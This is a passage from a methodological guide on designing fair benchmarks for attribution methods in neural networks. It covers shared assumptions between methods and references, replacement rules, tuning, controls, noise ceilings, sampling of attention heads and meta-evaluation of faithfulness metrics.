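The team writes down its claim before choosing any methods, because otherwise it could choose the reference after seeing which one makes its preferred method win. The claim might be, for example, that the scores predict how many logits the correct name's lead over the wrong name will fall by when the team replaces one head's output with its average.

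Madsen and colleagues' definition of faithfulness also requires a tolerance, which is easy to leave out. For example, a team might require an error below 0.1 logits for 95 percent of heads. Without such a threshold, the team could present almost any positive correlation as a success.

### Step 2: List what each method shares with the reference

The aim of this step is to find agreement that the design guarantees or makes likely.

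| Shared element | Example | How to expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement rule | Integrated gradients starts from a black image, and the test paints pixels black | Score the method under other rules as well |
| Gradients | The program that fills in an image follows the gradient of the classifier under test | Add a reference that needs no gradients |
| Additivity | The method and the reference both assume that effects add up | Change units together and measure the total effect |
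| Fitted data | The method learned from the effects that now score it | Score it on new prompts and new interventions |
| Stand-in model | The attributions and the reference both describe a probe | Intervene on the original model |

A benchmark and a method can reasonably share an element when the claim calls for it, and the list lets readers tell these matches from unintended ones.

Sarpong and Commey suggest similar checks for when two methods disagree. The first is to confirm that both methods explain the same output in terms of the same features. The next are to compare their baselines and what each treats as an absent feature, and to measure each method's approximation error against a longer computation. A disagreement is substantive only if it remains after these checks. The same checks are useful when a method and a reference agree, because people rarely investigate results they like.

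### Step 3: Score every method under every rule

A benchmark that uses a single replacement rule can't distinguish a good method from one that merely uses the same rule. Its designers should therefore measure effects under several rules and report the full table of results, including those where the method and the reference use different rules.

*Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI* (2021) contains a small table of this kind. RISE is an attribution method that runs a classifier on many randomly masked copies of an image and credits the pixels that were visible when the output was high. The paper modifies both RISE and the deletion test to reduce the effect of unfamiliar images, and marks the modified versions with a plus sign. The two modifications appear closely related. Lower scores are better.

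| Classifier and test | RISE | RISE+ | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary deletion | 0.411 | 0.354 | 14% |
| ResNet-50, Deletion+ | 0.256 | 0.192 | 25% |
| VGG-16, ordinary deletion | 0.398 | 0.372 | 7% |
| VGG-16, Deletion+ | 0.260 | 0.219 | 16% |

RISE+ has about twice the advantage on Deletion+, the test that resembles it, as on ordinary deletion. If a paper reported only Deletion+, readers couldn't tell how much of the gain came from the resemblance. The smaller gain on ordinary deletion is more convincing because that older test doesn't include the modification.

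If a method can be rebuilt for each rule, the table should include every version, as Dhawan's did for the fruit-fly network. Matched cells show how well a method estimates the effect it was built for, and mismatched cells show how far its scores carry over to other interventions.

### Step 4: Keep tuning apart from scoring

Choosing a method's settings on the data used to score it inflates its score. Suppose 18 settings are equally good and their scores differ only by independent, normally distributed noise. The highest-scoring one will on average score about 1.8 standard errors above its true value. If a competing method gets only one setting, the comparison favours the tuned method by that amount.

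The team can tune on a separate set of prompts and choose its comparisons in advance. Zhang and colleagues do both when they test corrections learned from earlier prompts. Their method raises another problem because it patches some components exactly and so has no error on them. A benchmark should count those patching runs as part of the method's computation and also report the error on the components that the method only estimated.

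Even an untuned method can share data with the reference. Suppose a team makes a claim about average effects over all prompts of this kind, but computes both the attributions and the measured effects on the same 200 prompts. If one head happens to have a larger effect on those prompts than it does on average, both the attributions and the measurements may overstate its effect. Using different prompts for each removes this shared error, but isn't necessary if the claim concerns only those 200 prompts.

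### Step 5: Enter controls alongside the methods

Random scores show what a method can achieve without any information about the model. A second useful control is to compute scores on a copy of the network with randomised weights. Sarpong and Commey note that an attribution can't be explaining the model if it barely changes when the weights do. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative signals on the way back through the network, fails this check. If scores from the randomised copy do well on a benchmark, the benchmark is rewarding something other than information about the trained model.

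Post-processed scores, such as Song and colleagues' blurred maps, show whether a test rewards changes that add no information about the model. For attention heads, the team could replace each head's score with its layer's average score. If the result improves, the test may be rewarding methods for finding the right layer rather than the right head.

Wang and Wang control for scattered masking by taking the top N pixels from Grad-CAM and masking a smaller number of them at random, instead of in order of score. This compares scattered and ordered masking within the same region, whereas random masking over the whole image also changes the region.

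The last control is the reference's own estimator, which shows the best attainable score. It should stand outside the ranking. For single deletions, leave-one-out matches the reference by definition. For infidelity, the best scores also have a known formula. If I is a random change to the input x and f is the model, then

φ* = E[I Iᵀ]⁻¹ E[I (f(x) − f(x − I))]

where E is the average over the random changes. These scores minimise infidelity, but the minimum need not be zero. For the product x₁ · x₂ at (1, 1), the best compromise is again ⅔ for each feature if setting x₁, x₂ or both to zero is equally likely.

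| Scores for x₁ and x₂ | Infidelity |
|---|---|
| Best possible: ⅔, ⅔ | 0.111 |
| Shapley values: ½, ½ | 0.167 |
| Gradient: 1, 1 | 0.333 |
| No credit: 0, 0 | 1.000 |

An infidelity of 0.167 looks poor beside a perfect score of 0, but no pair of additive scores can get below 0.111.

### Step 6: Find the noise limit

As with training data, noise in the reference limits even a perfect method's score. It can also make a lucky method appear better than its rivals. To estimate the noise, the team splits its 200 prompts into two halves, averages each head's effect within each half, and computes the Pearson correlation r between the two sets of averages. The reliability of the averages over all 200 prompts is then about

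2r / (1 + r)

and a method that knew the true average effects would have an expected correlation of about the square root of this with the reference. If r is 0.6, the reliability is 0.75 and the limit is 0.87. A method that scores 0.85 has almost nothing left to gain on this benchmark.

The team should also repeat any replacement that involves a random choice, such as drawing a value from another prompt. Zeroing a head twice on the same prompt gives the same result apart from rounding, so repeating it does not show how the result varies between prompts. To compare two methods, the team can repeatedly draw new samples from its 200 prompts, recompute both scores each time, and count how often the methods' ranking changes.

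### Step 7: Add a test of another kind

A method could pass all the previous steps because its assumptions match something all the references in the table share. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) points out that tests based on perturbation or retraining use inputs or a model that differ from those in actual use. Adding more replacement rules doesn't change this.

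The team could train a copy of the model to rely on a planted cue, then check whether each method finds the heads that transmit it. They would have to build the route through those heads as well as plant the cue. A simpler option is to disable several heads at once and compare the total effect with the methods' predictions. This still depends on a replacement rule, but it tests whether the effects of disabling single heads can guide the removal of a group of heads, which the team intends to do.

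If the results conflict, the team should narrow its claim instead of averaging the results. A method that predicts single effects well and joint effects badly is suitable for choosing which head to examine next, but not which fifty heads to remove together.

### How many runs this takes

Patching 500 heads on 200 prompts under three replacement rules takes 500 × 200 × 3 = 300,000 runs, or a little over eight hours at ten runs a second. Patching a sample of 50 heads takes 30,000 runs, or 50 minutes.

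To draw the sample, the team can sort the heads by estimated effect, divide them into ten groups of 50, and choose five at random from each group. This gives an unbiased estimate of a method's average error over all 500 heads. Scoring every method on the same 50 heads also makes comparisons between methods more precise. Taking the 50 heads with the largest estimates would not work, because their errors can be very different from those of the other heads.

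The estimated average error would be right on average over many samples, but the team has only one sample, and it may miss a small number of heads with large errors. In an example with GPT-2, Zhang and colleagues found that four components accounted for 80 percent of attribution patching's error. If the same were true of the team's 500 heads, a simple random sample of 50 would miss all four about 66 percent of the time, and the estimated average error would then be about a fifth of the true value. If the four errors were equal in size, a sample that included exactly one of the four heads would overestimate the average by a factor of about 2.2.

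Stratifying the sample doesn't solve this problem. If all four heads are in the group with the largest estimates, choosing five of its 50 heads misses all four about 65 percent of the time. The team could instead measure every head in that group and five from each of the other nine, then weight each measured head by the number of heads it represents. This takes 95 heads and 57,000 runs. It could still miss a head that has a large effect but an estimate near zero, which is a known error of gradient-based estimates.

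The team could instead use the 30,000 runs to measure all 500 heads on 20 prompts. The standard error of each head's average effect would then be about 3.2 times as large as with 200 prompts. Measuring every head is better for checking whether a method finds the most important ones. Measuring a sample of heads on 200 prompts is better for estimating typical error, provided that no small group of heads dominates that error.

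### Testing the metrics themselves

Researchers have also tried to test evaluation metrics directly. *Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes* (2024) notes that without a ground truth for a model's reasoning, it is hard to say how much more reliable one metric is than another.

Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023), in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, work without ground truth by testing only whether a metric behaves consistently. Their program, MetaQuantus, adds noise to an image or to a network's weights, then recomputes the attributions and the metric. If the noise is too weak to change the predicted class, the metric's scores and its ranking of methods should stay the same. If the noise is strong enough to change the class, the scores should change and get worse. The overall mark is the average of four results, each between 0 and 1.

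On ImageNet, pixel-flipping, a deletion test for images, scored 0.698. Faithfulness correlation, which compares the summed attribution scores of random groups of pixels with the effects of changing them, scored only 0.480. Under weak noise, faithfulness correlation gave an attribution method the same rank as before in 33 to 34 percent of cases. With three methods, random ranks would match a third of the time, so its rankings were no more stable than chance, which is a good reason not to rely on it for single images.

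The overall mark is harder to interpret. One of its four parts is an average p-value from a test of whether weak noise changed the scores. When noise makes no systematic difference, p-values average about 0.5, and most metrics scored close to that. A perfect metric would therefore usually get an overall mark of about 0.875 rather than 1.

MetaQuantus doesn't solve the problem of circularity. A metric called *complexity* measures only how spread out an attribution map is, not whether the map fits the model. Yet its rankings never changed under weak noise, and it scored 0.562 overall, higher than faithfulness correlation. Similarly, a metric that scored every method by its similarity to integrated gradients would put integrated gradients first however much noise one added. Hedström and colleagues acknowledge that a reliable metric need not be valid, meaning it may not measure what it is supposed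 to.

Testing a metric's validity requires cases where the right answer is known. Chan and colleagues assumed that real attributions are better than random ones. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, instead use language models edited so that the reasons for their answers are known. They might edit one copy of a model to treat Rihanna as a researcher and another to treat her as a lawyer. Both copies answer "No" when asked whether she is a singer, but for different reasons. For the "researcher" copy, a good metric should score the explanation "she is a researcher" higher than "she is a lawyer". They tested seven metrics on four kinds of task, and all seven often did no better than guessing.

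These metrics evaluate explanations written in words, so the result doesn't directly apply to attribution scores. But a researcher could use the same design to test attribution metrics, by training two classifiers that make the same predictions from different planted cues and checking whether a metric gives a higher score to the attribution that marks the cue the classifier uses.

The test still depends on whether the edits work as intended. In the main experiments, Zaman and Srivastava edited the models by adding the new facts to the prompt, and used explanations written to fit those facts. A model might answer "No" just because the prompt contradicts what it learned in training, whichever profession the prompt names. Neither explanation would then describe the model's reasoning, so a metric that didn't score one above the other would not be wrong.

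### What to report

Sarpong and Commey propose a checklist of ten items for studies that use feature attributions:

1. The model, its training, and the output under explanation.
2. What counts as a feature, and any grouping, smoothing or normalisation.
3. The baseline.
4. What the method treats as an absent feature.
5. The path from the baseline, or the way the method samples combinations of features.
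6. The mathematical properties that the method does and doesn't guarantee.
7. The number of samples or steps, the random seeds and the uncertainty.
8. The result of at least one check with randomised weights or randomised training labels.
9. At least one measure of faithfulness and one of stability.
10. The known ways in which the method can fail in this setting.

They present it as a proposal, not an agreed standard, and it covers only feature attribution. Most of the items would also be useful for component attribution and training data attribution.

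The checklist would prevent a lot of confusion, but it doesn't cover what the method shares with the metric in item 9. One of the paper's examples uses integrated gradients with a blurred-image baseline to explain an image classifier, and reports an area of 0.74 under the insertion curve. Insertion tests often start from a blurred image too, but the example doesn't specify whether this one did. If it did, the method and its test used the same replacement rule, and a reader couldn't tell from the ten checklist items.

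Another example gives an infidelity of 0.012 for a credit model, but not the score of random attributions or the lowest attainable value, so the reader can't tell whether 0.012 is good. A benchmark report should therefore include each metric's replacement rule, the elements the metric shares with each method, the control scores, the noise limit, and every setting the evaluators tried, including those they dropped.
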